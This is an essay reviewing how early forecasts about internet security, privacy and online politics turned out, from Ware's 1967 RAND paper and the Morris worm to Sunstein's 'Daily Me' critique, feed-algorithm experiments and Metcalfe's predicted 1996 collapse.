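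Cascio's mistake resembles one in the 1982 videotex study, which described how customers would deal with a company but included little about how they would deal with each other. His was less excusable, because Facebook had hundreds of millions of users by the 2009–10 survey.

Cascio also said that futurists in the 2000s had correctly noticed that the internet let marginalised groups find each other, but had assumed that this was good. They forgot that some groups are marginalised because they are harmful. He may be too hard on the profession here, because 48 percent of the respondents in 2004 had expected zealots to benefit in this way. However, that prediction doesn't seem to have affected the more hopeful forecasts that followed.

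Boese's surprise is perhaps the most instructive, because she had been confident and right about the direction of change. She had studied polarised online groups since the 1990s and expected the internet to drive people to extremes. But she thought this required the social distance of being online, and did not expect it to spread to families at home. She also did not foresee feeds in which software chooses what each person sees, which barely existed in 2008. She blamed cable television at least as much as the internet.

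Carr wrote the most accurate of the warnings in the 2007–08 survey. He predicted that by 2020 the internet would have let businesses and governments monitor and manipulate people "on a scale never before imaginable". Most people would have traded their privacy for convenience and lower prices, knowingly or not, and the line between marketing and manipulation would have largely disappeared. Carr gave a date and a mechanism but no measurable size for the effect. His forecast already stood out in 2008, when Anderson and Rainie printed it near the front of their report as one of the most revealing answers they had received.

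## Early warnings about privacy and computer security

When Carr made that forecast, computer specialists had been warning about privacy and security for about forty years. Many of their warnings came true, and some included practical advice that companies and officials could have followed at the time.

### Ware's 1967 paper

In April 1967, two years before ARPANET opened, Willis Ware chaired a conference session on how shared computers leak information. Ware was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US military. Computers had begun to serve many people at once, through terminals connected by telephone lines. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) listed the ways information could escape from such a system. Someone could tap the lines or copy a file, an engineer could bypass the protections during a repair, or a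 user could secretly alter the software.

Ware expected the incentives to break in to grow as organisations stored more private information. He wrote that computer networks would "inevitably go international", and asked whether a foreign government might set its professionals to work on a company's network. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. Ware also warned designers not to rely on users' goodwill, because people on a commercial network might not be under a common authority. He was less accurate about scale, since he thought espionage against companies' computers might be less serious than against military ones.

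Ware deliberately did no more than name these harms. He proposed that the speakers "not prejudge the risk" and leave each installation to decide how much protection it wanted. For the same session, Petersen and Turn (1967), in *System Implications of Information Privacy*, already described countermeasures such as passwords that work only once, and thought engineers could keep the cost in proportion to the protection wanted.

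### The 1970 task force

In October 1967 ARPA, the Defense Department agency planning ARPANET, organised a task force on computer security with Ware as chairman. Lawrence Roberts, who managed the ARPANET project, sat on its steering group, so the network's builders had the warning from the start.

In *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a Defense Science Board task force explained that computers would remain hard to secure because operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test every condition that might arise. Designers would leave loopholes, and users would combine actions in ways the designers had not foreseen. The task force recommended that skilled outsiders try to break into a system before anyone certified it, a service security firms now sell. It also expected security to cost least if engineers considered it before designing the hardware and software.

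The task force also explained that it gave no probability of a leak because nobody could list all the ways a complex system might fail. It could not estimate the cost of protection either. This was honest, but managers had to weigh an unknown risk against an unknown expense, and only the expense would appear in the next year's budget.

Few managers outside the defence world could read the report because officials, fearing that readers would take it for government policy, had marked it Confidential. The Defense Science Board admitted, however, that it contained nothing a well-stocked technical library lacked. ARPA declassified it in 1975, and RAND reissued it for a wider readership in 1979. Secrecy explains only part of the neglect, since Ware's 1967 paper was public. *Ware to Start?*, a 2001 paper on teaching computer security, recommended that students begin with the 1970 report because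 its account of the problems was still valid.

### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one internet computer to the next. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself anyway, so copies piled up until machines slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though that figure began as a guess. The US General Accounting Office estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million.

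The worm got in through weaknesses that Ware and his colleagues had described. The mail program on many machines had a debugging feature that let a remote sender run commands. The task force had warned in 1970 about such "trap doors", which programmers build for their own convenience and mean to close before anyone uses the system. The worm also guessed passwords, partly from a list of 432 words, and Ware had written in 1967 that using the same password repeatedly might be unwise. Its other main method was to send a program more text than it could hold, so that the computer ran the excess as instructions.

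Within weeks, DARPA (formerly ARPA) paid for an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre helped people recover from attacks, but it could not make companies write safer software. In July 2001, the Code Red worm used the same overflow technique against Microsoft's web server software and infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

### "Computers at Risk"

The most thorough warning before the public came online was *Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government. The committee expected the well-publicised abuses of the time to become "more common and even more disruptive", and made recommendations specific enough to check.

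| Recommended in 1991 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Ship systems with their security features turned on | Microsoft turned on Windows's built-in firewall by default in 2004 |
| Review the limits on exporting encryption products | The US government lifted most of them in 2000 |
| Collect reports of security incidents in one place | In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents |
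| Create an Information Security Foundation, ideally with a charter from Congress | Congress never did |

The National Research Council report opens with a warning that tomorrow's terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". No terrorist has done so in the 35 years since, so the warning has been a false alarm so far.

The growth in crime, by contrast, is well documented. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, up from $1.07 billion in 2015. These totals leave out victims who never complained, and part of the rise may come from more people knowing where to report. About 83 percent of the 2024 losses came from fraud, such as fake investments and payment requests from someone posing as a supplier. Ware and his successors wrote mostly about intruders who defeat a machine's protections, but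 the biggest reported losses now come from criminals who persuade legitimate users to send them money.

### The 1973 report on personal records

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set up a committee on computer records about people, and Ware became its chairman the following year. Most members felt no urgency at first but changed their minds as they heard from more than 100 witnesses. In *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), they concluded that record systems were increasingly able to affect people, who had little power over them.

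One of their examples was a national register of drivers who had lost their licences. Because searching it was cheap, most states checked every applicant instead of only the suspicious ones. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, and staff cut these to about 500, of which roughly a quarter were still wrong. Although the system was well meant and worked as its designers intended, about 125 people a day might have to prove that no state had taken away their licence.

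The committee proposed five principles:

- No organisation should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People should be able to find out what a record contains and how the organisation uses it.
- People should be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People should be able to correct their records.
- Organisations should keep data reliable and prevent its misuse.

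It asked Congress to impose these on all automated systems of personal data, public and private, with criminal penalties and a right to sue. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, but that law covered federal agencies and left out most companies. Ware (1974), in *Computer Privacy and Computer Security*, had supported a similar division, with a broad law for the public sector only and specific laws for private companies as problems appeared. The United States has roughly followed this approach since. Ware's position was surprising because Ware (1970), in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, had worried that profit-seeking operators might neither know nor care what their clients did with data, and had wanted safeguards before data banks spread. So officials had already seen, and mostly set aside, a design for a general law before the privacy warning of 1982 and the Commerce Department's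 single sentence on harms in 1998.

The best-known later violation of the third principle began in 2013, when Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, made a personality quiz that ran on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook then let apps collect data about their users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had not installed the quiz. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, in breach of Facebook's terms. Facebook found out in 2015 but did not tell the people affected until 2018. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion over its privacy practices, about 26 days of its revenue that year. Investigators documented the misuse well, but nobody has shown that it changed many votes.

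The committee had anticipated this kind of leak. It thought "authorized" access for "unauthorized" purposes was a bigger problem than outsiders breaking in, and Kogan had Facebook's permission to collect the data.

### Agre's capture model

Philip Agre, a researcher trained in artificial intelligence, thought people had the wrong picture of the threat to privacy. His *Surveillance and capture* (1994) contrasts two models of privacy. In the surveillance model, a Big Brother secretly watches people who go about their lives as before. In the capture model, an organisation rearranges an activity so that a computer can record it as it happens.

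Agre described capture as a series of steps. Analysts divide an activity into basic units and work out the rules for combining them. The organisation then makes people work in those units, installs equipment to record each one, and stores and studies the results. Facebook's "Like" button, which appeared fifteen years later, is a clear example. It turned vague reactions to friends' news into a standard unit that computers could count and Facebook could use to sell advertising.

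In a July 1994 newsletter, preserved by Elon University, Agre described trucking companies following their trucks and warehouses tracking goods by bar code, and wrote that such schemes could serve "both good and ill". People now often describe him as a prophet. A 2021 *Washington Post* article, quoted on the blog Roughly Daily, credits him with foreseeing that many different bodies, and not one government, would collect data on everything in society. That gives him slightly too much credit, because he was explaining a practice he could already see. His account is more useful than most predictions because it gives a mechanism, but it has no date or size that could be checked against what happened.

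The table compares the main ideas in the two works with the tracking that now pays for much of the web.

| Idea | Fit with advertising-funded tracking |
|---|---|
| People must give up control of their data or do without a service (1973) | Good, since most free services work this way |
| Organisations hold records that people don't know about (1973) | Good, since few people can name the data brokers that hold files on them |
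| Organisations treat people as members of statistical groups (1973) | Good, since advertisers buy audiences that software has sorted by likely behaviour |
| Combining unrelated files into dossiers costs too much, especially outside government (1973) | Poor, though the committee was describing its own time |
| Competition restrains companies' record-keeping (1973) | Poor, since companies have competed to collect more |
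| Organisations reshape activities so that computers can record them (1994) | Good for likes, follows and ratings, but poor for hidden trackers |

The last row is still in dispute. An essay on the site non.copyriot argues that "surveillance" is entirely the wrong word for current data collection and that Agre's model describes it better. This is persuasive for what people do inside an app. But a tracker that follows someone from a news site to a shoe shop watches in secret without reorganising what that person does, which fits the older surveillance model exactly.

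### Why the warnings changed little

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, gave the best-known explanation in a 2001 paper, *Why Information Security Is Hard*. He argued that security fails largely because the people who could improve it do not bear the losses when it fails.

Anderson first argued that buyers cannot judge security, borrowing an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers would offer about $1,500, the average value, but the owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once buyers learn this, the price falls to $1,000 and only the bad cars sell. Software buyers likewise won't pay extra for security they can't judge. Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading computer maker, spent most of the 1980s building a highly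 secure system for its VAX machines, then cancelled it in 1990, shortly before release, partly because it expected too few customers.

In markets with the network effects that DeLong and Summers described, an early lead can become permanent. Security work delays a product's release and makes work harder for the outside programmers a company wants to attract. Anderson concluded that it is rational for the company to ship the product quickly and fix it by the third version, even though the 1970 task force had already explained that adding security later costs more.

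Finally, criminals use badly protected computers to attack third parties, so much of the loss falls on people other than the computers' owners. Anderson wrote that a person might pay $100 to protect a computer from viruses, but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon.

Attackers also have a statistical advantage. In one of Anderson's examples, a product has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will therefore find about one flaw. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only about 1 percent.

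Much of this was already in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk*. The committee had written that consumers could not choose products wisely, that vendors had few incentives to improve, and that one careless user could harm many others, like a polluting factory in a crowded area. The report's bibliography lists Akerlof's article. In 1967, Ware had already expected owners of private data to pay for protection only against the threat as they saw it. The specialists had therefore forecast both the harm and why people would do little about it.

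Anderson's evidence that incentives matter came from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer and was nearly impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security and lost less to fraud. A comparison of a few countries can't rule out other causes, but it fits the theory well.

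Economics is only part of the explanation. The 1991 committee also blamed the US government for infighting and underfunding civilian security. The incentives are worse for privacy than Anderson's account of security implies. A software company suffers at least some embarrassment when its customers' machines fail, but a company that sells targeted advertising earns more from each fact it collects.

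### Would earlier rules have done more harm than good?

Some people think the warnings deserved to be ignored. When RAND's 1970 report appeared online in 2000, Assange (2000), who later founded WikiLeaks, called its publication a sad day for humanity on a security mailing list. He thought controls like those in the report would crush "unforseen creativity". He offered no evidence, but there is a serious argument behind the remark. The 1970 task force had thought it unwise, for the time being, to let one system serve both people with security clearances and strangers on unprotected lines. A network that applied such caution to everyone would not have become the internet. Berners-Lee could launch the web without asking anyone's permission because the network did not control what its users ran on it.

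Later research has measured some downsides of privacy rules. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found in 2011 that after European countries restricted tracking, online advertisements there became about 65 percent less effective at changing what people said they would buy. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the European Union's 2018 data protection law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. The $16.6 billion in reported crime losses is small by comparison, equal to about 1.4 percent of American online retail sales in 2024. But the losses are spread unevenly, with people over 60 reporting nearly $5 billion of them.

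Sweden provides a rough test of the counter-view. In 1973, a year after a Swedish committee on personal data published its report, Sweden passed the first national data protection law, which required organisations to get a permit before keeping computer files on people. In 2000 about 46 percent of Swedes were online, a slightly higher share than in the United States, so strict early rules did not keep Swedes off the internet. But Sweden was rich, its people used many services that Americans had built under looser rules, and in 1998 it replaced the permit system, which had become unworkable. The counter-view is a strong argument against licensing and closed networks, but a much weaker one against less burdensome advice, such as shipping products with their protections turned on or asking before using data for a new purpose.

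### Warnings that led to protection

Some warnings worked. According to The IT Law Wiki, the 1973 principles formed the basis of the privacy guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 1980. European law has since applied similar principles to companies. Congress acted quickly when the threat felt personal to its members. In 1987 a newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented, and by the end of 1988 Congress had made it illegal for video shops to disclose such records.

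In 1990 the software company Lotus announced Marketplace: Households, a set of compact discs with names, addresses and estimated incomes for about 120 million Americans. Critics spread the news by email, about 30,000 people asked Lotus to remove their names, and the company cancelled the product in January 1991. *How the Marriage of Management and Computing Intensifies the Struggle*, which opens with this case, traces the demand for personal data to managers whose training and rewards favour data-heavy analysis. Cancelling the discs did not reduce that demand. Equifax, the credit bureau that had supplied the data, went on collecting it, and in 2017 intruders stole the records of about 147 million people from its computers through a software flaw for which a fix had been available for two months.

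## Early predictions of democracy and division online

Ware and Agre worried about what organisations would learn about people. In the 1990s, other forecasters asked how politics would change once people could talk to anyone and choose their own news. Those writing for a wide audience mostly expected freer and friendlier societies, while a few academics thought people might sort themselves into separate groups.

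### Forecasts of freedom and peace

On February 8, 1996, President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that restricted indecent speech online. John Perry Barlow replied the same day from Davos, Switzerland, with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Barlow (1996) told governments that they had no sovereignty over the network and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". Most of the text is a demand, but it contains two predictions. Barlow expected the "guard posts" that China, Russia, Singapore, the United States and others were putting up online to work only "for a small time", and he expected users to settle their own disputes on the basis of the Golden Rule.

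Negroponte was just as hopeful. In *Being Digital* (1995), as preserved by Elon University, he wrote that digital technology could draw people into "greater world harmony", because children would no longer have to choose their friends from the neighbourhood. Kluver (2001), in *New media and the end of nationalism*, quotes him as saying in November 1997 that in twenty years children used to learning about other countries with a mouse click "are not going to know what nationalism is". He repeated the idea in 1998.

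Stephen Downes, the Canadian researcher who later answered the Pew surveys, thought Negroponte was probably right about world peace. In *Two Things*, Downes (1997) argued that people online would come to belong to many communities at once, and so have more friends and more to lose from violence. He expected this to take decades and did not think the network alone would end war. Jon Katz wrote in *Wired* in 1997 that the "Digital Nation" pointed towards "a more rational, less dogmatic approach to politics". Jacobin's *The End of History Was a Hell of a Drug* (2022) includes this in its list of bad predictions.

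### The Daily Me

Negroponte called his personalised newspaper "The Daily Me". He thought a reader might pay *The Boston Globe* more for ten well-chosen pages than for a hundred ordinary ones, according to the extract kept by Elon University. The 1982 videotex study had warned that news tailored in this way need not be varied or objective. Negroponte saw part of the problem, writing that on a Sunday afternoon people would prefer "The Daily Us", full of things they had never known they were interested in. He proposed an on-screen knob to turn personalisation up or down, with a slider to move political coverage from left to right.

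### A model of how cheap contact divides people

In December 1996 Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, of MIT's business school, presented a careful early argument that the internet might divide people. *Electronic Communities* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997), a version dated the following March, set out a mathematical model and asked whether the internet would produce a "global village" or "cyberbalkans", meaning groups as separate as those that mountains had kept apart in the Balkans.

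The model assumes that people have limited attention. By May 1996, the search engine AltaVista had indexed more than 33 million pages and articles. Someone who read a page every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would have needed more than five years to read the pages it added each month. Each person in the model can therefore keep up with only a fixed number of contacts, however many people the network lets them reach.

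Easier contact increases the number of people within reach. If attention were unlimited, everyone would talk to everyone and all groups would merge. Because attention is limited, people have to choose among those they can reach, and distance no longer determines whom they talk to.

The last factor is people's preferences. Those who prefer others like themselves can now choose only such people as contacts, whereas before they were limited to whoever lived nearby. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson illustrated this with an example of twelve people, four of each of three types. They scored the similarity of any two people's knowledge from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). When people could reach only their neighbours, the average similarity was 0.77. When they could reach everyone and chose only their own type, it fell to 0.27. All of the remaining similarity comes from pairs of the same type,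 which make up 18 of the 66 possible pairs.

A two-group example shows when easier contact brings people together and when it separates them. Suppose everyone is on the left or the right and has room for ten contacts, and that in a typical town six of the ten are on a person's own side. Each person starts with one unit of knowledge from their own side and gains one unit from each contact, of the kind that contact's side holds. Someone on the left then has 7 units of left-wing knowledge and 4 of right-wing knowledge, and someone on the right has the reverse. Their similarity on Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's measure is (7 × 4 + 4 × 7) / (7² + 4²) = 56/65, or 0.86.

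| Situation | Contacts on own side | Contacts on other side | Similarity of left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbours only, in a mixed town | 6 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Anyone, with a mild taste for one's own side | 7 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Anyone, with a strong taste for one's own side | 9 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Anyone, with a taste for variety | 5 | 5 | 0.98 |

Easier contact brings people together at first because it ends their isolation. After that, the effect depends on whether their tastes are narrower or broader than their surroundings. A small preference for similar contacts is enough to separate people, since choosing seven similar contacts instead of six cuts the similarity between them by almost a quarter. Being able to keep up with more contacts doesn't help if the additional ones are of the same kind.

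Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also expected tastes to change. Someone with a casual interest in politics might join a group devoted to one cause, learn mostly about that cause, and want more of it. They thought some separation could be useful, because specialists who work together often produce more. But they pointed out that some discoveries need people from different fields to meet, as when a father and son combined physics and geology to work out that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs.

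They wrote that no single outcome was inevitable, so this is another harm that was named but not predicted. The warning is still more useful than most, because they stated the condition under which the harm would occur, and others could check that condition.

### Sunstein's "Republic.com"

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, brought the worry to a much larger audience with his 2001 book *Republic.com*, which criticised the "Daily Me". *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001) argued that a democracy needs people to come across views they did not choose and to share some common experiences. General newspapers and the evening news had supplied both. By 2001 a site called Zatso offered "a personal newscast", and the head of the search engine Excite said about 43 percent of its users had personalised their pages.

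Sunstein's main addition was group polarisation, a finding that psychologists had reproduced in more than a dozen countries. When like-minded people discuss a question, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view. Sunstein gives two reasons in *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an excerpt from the book. A group that already leans against gun control will hear many arguments against it and few for it. People also want the group's approval, so they move towards what seems to be its main view. He adds that false rumours could spread quickly through such groups, because each person takes the others' belief as evidence. In Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model, people drift apart because they learn different things, but in Sunstein's account, group discussion also changes what they think about things they already know.

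Sunstein's evidence that this was happening online was thin. Of the 60 political websites he looked at, 35 linked to like-minded sites and only 9 linked to opponents, according to Powe (2003), in *Disease and Cure?*. Sunstein also wrote that he didn't need to predict that most people would speak only with the like-minded, because there was a risk if some did. In the paperback edition he called the internet good for democracy on balance. He also credited closed groups with some benefits, because the antislavery and civil rights movements had grown partly out of discussion among people who agreed.

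Powe, a law professor at the University of Texas, thought either Sunstein's account of the problem or his remedy had to be wrong. Sunstein mainly wanted websites to link to opposing views, and Powe doubted that people on their way to extremism would click on the links, or change their minds if they did. In *Shaking Hands*, the sociologist Michael Schudson called the concern "exaggerated" because people share the experiences of everyday life as well as the news.

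### Did the internet spread democracy?

Barlow's prediction about guard posts failed in China, the first country on his list. Clinton made a similar prediction in March 2000, joking that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail jello to the wall. China has since built the world's largest system for blocking foreign sites and removing domestic posts. One reason, which Kluver noticed in 2001, is that the methods companies had developed to identify and track their customers also made it easier for the Chinese government to track its citizens.

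The optimists also assumed that people would seek out censored news once they could get it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in an experiment on nearly 1,800 university students in Beijing, published in 2019, in which they gave some of the students free software to bypass censorship. Almost half of those students never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. But when Chen and Yang also encouraged students to read such sites for a few months, the students kept reading them afterwards and became more critical of the government.

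Negroponte's forecast about nationalism was for 2017, a year after Britain voted to leave the European Union and the year Donald Trump took office promising to put "America first". Negroponte seems to have abandoned the forecast before then, as the Long Now Foundation (2013) reports that he called nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet".

Kluver had already tested the idea on the April 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter. Posts on CNN's online China forum jumped from about 20 a day to more than 3,600, and one post recommended bombing China. Hackers in both countries attacked hundreds of websites. The share of Americans who saw China as an adversary or a serious problem rose from 61 percent in March 2000 to 70 percent after the collision. That comparison can't separate the internet's effect from the collision's, but it doesn't support the forecast of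 peace.

The optimists' predictions about protest were more accurate. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied Russia's December 2011 demonstrations across more than 600 cities. The social network VK had spread first to the home towns of people who had studied with its founder, so the researchers could separate its effect from other differences between cities. They found that 10 percent more VK users led to 19 percent more protesters. VK helped people organise but did not turn them against the government, which had slightly more support where VK was more common.

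In the largest study of trust, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) compared the spread of 3G mobile internet with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Going from no 3G coverage to full coverage reduced the share of people with confidence in their government by roughly six percentage points. The drop occurred only where the government did not censor the internet, and it was larger where the traditional press was censored. The drop was partly a response to real corruption. In European elections, governing parties lost votes where 3G arrived, while populist opposition parties gained votes and other opposition parties did not.

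This kind of fall in trust is hard to count as a success or failure for the early forecasts. Optimists had promised better-informed citizens who would stop trusting corrupt governments, but few of them expected populists to gain from it.

In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy. They found that digital media tended to go with more political participation and better-informed citizens, most often in autocracies and new democracies. It also tended to go with lower trust, more populism and more polarisation, most often in established democracies. Most of the studies were correlational, so they can't show which came first. But the pattern suggests that the optimists, who mostly lived in established democracies, described benefits that went largely to people elsewhere.

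Even there, the benefits have not produced a wave of new democracies. Freedom House, a Washington research group that rates political rights around the world, found that freedom declined in more countries than it improved in every year from 2006 to 2024.

### How separate are people online?

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro made the best-known early measurement of division online, using data on American visitors to 1,379 news and opinion sites in 2009. On the sites that the average conservative visited, 60.6 percent of the visitors with a political leaning were conservative. On the sites that the average liberal visited, 53.1 percent were conservative. The difference, 7.5 percentage points, measures how much conservatives and liberals visited different sites.

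| Where people met news or each other | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Local newspapers | 4.8 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 |
| People with whom they discussed politics | 39.4 |

This is nearly a direct test of the 1996 model, in which easier contact separates people if their online choices are narrower than their local surroundings. In 2009, Americans' online news choices were much broader than their neighbourhoods. Most people visited a few large sites, as Powe had expected. In 2017, Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that polarisation in the United States had grown most among the oldest adults, who used the internet least.

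Friendships on social media fit the model better. Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic studied 10.1 million American users in 2015. If liberals had seen political and other serious news at random, about 45 percent of it would have been the kind conservatives usually shared. Among the stories their friends shared, the figure was 24 percent. Facebook's ranking software then made liberals about 8 percent less likely to see such a story and conservatives about 5 percent less likely to see one from the other side. At that time, people's choice of friends limited what they saw far more than Facebook's ranking did.

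### When the platform chooses

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson mainly described people who choose their own contacts. They mentioned that companies might filter news and advertising for people, "with or without their foreknowledge and consent", but left this out of the mathematics. On today's large platforms, software selects posts from accounts that users follow and, increasingly, from accounts they don't. A user with broad tastes may still get a narrow feed, and the reverse is also possible. Researchers therefore face the question of how this selection affects people's opinions.

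The largest experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both platforms, let outside academics design the studies with its staff. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some users posts in chronological order for three months, in samples of 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, and could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

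These results have limits. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the ordinary feed may have been unusually mild. Participants had also used the platforms for years, and three months may be too short to undo any effects of that use.

Two newer experiments, both on X (formerly Twitter), did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the content of the feed without the company's help. Their browser extension used a language model to check each post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts expressing at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of the average feed.

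For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more for others. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the comparison group did, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The effects are still small. Answers on such scales typically have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, so each effect is about 0.1 standard deviations, too small for Nyhan's experiment to have ruled out.

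Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for the earlier null results. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in the other direction.

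The difference seems to come from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists and fewer from traditional news organisations. Users began following the activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. If Facebook's feed had worked in a similar way, turning it off in 2020 would have come too late to show its effect. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people identified with, and they suggest on the University of St.Gallen site that party identity may take longer than a few weeks to change.

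Their result also differs from the predictions of Sunstein and the 1996 model, in which like-minded people moved away from others by choice. On X, the average user moved in one political direction because of what the company's software selected.

### How the forecasts scored

| Prediction | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will fail to control the network (Barlow, 1996) | "A small time" | Wrong for China |
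| Users will govern themselves (Barlow, 1996) | None | Mostly wrong, since companies and governments make the rules |
| Children will not know what nationalism is (Negroponte, 1997) | 2017 | Wrong |
| Politics will become more rational and less dogmatic (Katz, 1997) | None | No clear sign of it |
| Cheap contact will separate people whose tastes are narrow (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996) | None | Right for friendships on Facebook, wrong for news sites in 2009 |
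| Like-minded groups online will become more extreme (Sunstein, 2001) | None | Probably right for some groups, with small or no effects on most users |

The optimists made bolder forecasts and were more clearly wrong, although mobile phones and social networks did help people organise and learn about corruption. The pessimists were closer to the truth, partly because they claimed less. Hindsight has also improved their reputation. Many people now remember Sunstein as having predicted that everyone would live in an echo chamber, but he expressly declined to predict this, and it has not happened.

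Sunstein's remedy has held up less well than his warning. In a 2018 study, Chris Bail and colleagues tested a similar approach by paying Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, while Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

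## Early fears of network collapse, pornography and loneliness

Sunstein and the other scholars who worried about online division did not say how likely it was, so later events could hardly prove them wrong. Other pessimists of the 1990s gave a year or a percentage, and some were badly mistaken. Critics who list only the harms that forecasters missed leave out these mistaken predictions, which makes the 1990s debate look more hopeful than it was.

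### Metcalfe and the collapse of 1996

Bob Metcalfe co-invented Ethernet, the usual way of wiring computers together within a building, and founded the networking company 3Com. On December 4, 1995, in his column for the trade magazine *InfoWorld*, he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University's database includes the eleven reasons he gave. One was a joke that arguments about online pornography would swamp the pornography itself. The table compares the main serious reasons with what happened.

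| Subject | What Metcalfe expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Overloads, with flat monthly fees too low to pay for new lines | Flat fees survived, and companies laid far too much fibre |
| Investors | They would notice their losses in January 1996 | They noticed in 2000 |
| Payments | Little commerce without a cheap way to pay tiny sums | Shoppers used credit cards |
| Advertising | Companies would not pay for a medium they could not measure | Online advertising in the US grew from about $0.3 billion in 1996 to $8 billion in 2000 |
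| Security | Break-ins would drive companies behind firewalls and out of reach | Companies installed firewalls and stayed connected |
| Standards | A standards war would tear the web apart | Microsoft and Netscape fought over browsers, but the web held together |
| Phone monopolies | Local phone companies would not upgrade their lines | Largely right for a few years, since most homes still used slow dial-up connections in 2000 |

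Several of these worries were reasonable, but Metcalfe was wrong to think they would all reach a crisis within thirteen months. Investors kept funding unprofitable growth until 2000, and by then the network had the capacity he thought nobody would finance.

In a March 1996 column, which Khare (1996) reposted in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*, Metcalfe repeated his forecast of collapse but said he was optimistic about the internet in the long run. He cited a projection by the research firm IDC of more than 200 million web users in 2000, about half the number of internet users that ITU later counted.

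Metcalfe's forecast of a collapse had a date, but he changed what counted as one. In July 1996 Per Gregers Bilse quoted Metcalfe's definition to an internet engineering mailing list as more than 50,000 people losing access for more than an hour. By April 1997 Metcalfe was using a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lose a billion hours of access, which is 20,000 times the earlier threshold.

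The worst outage of 1996, at AOL in August, came to 118 million user-hours by his count. That was more than 2,000 times the first threshold but only 12 percent of the second. The count overstated the loss because it equals AOL's roughly 6.2 million subscribers multiplied by the 19 hours of the outage, as if every subscriber had wanted to be online the whole time.

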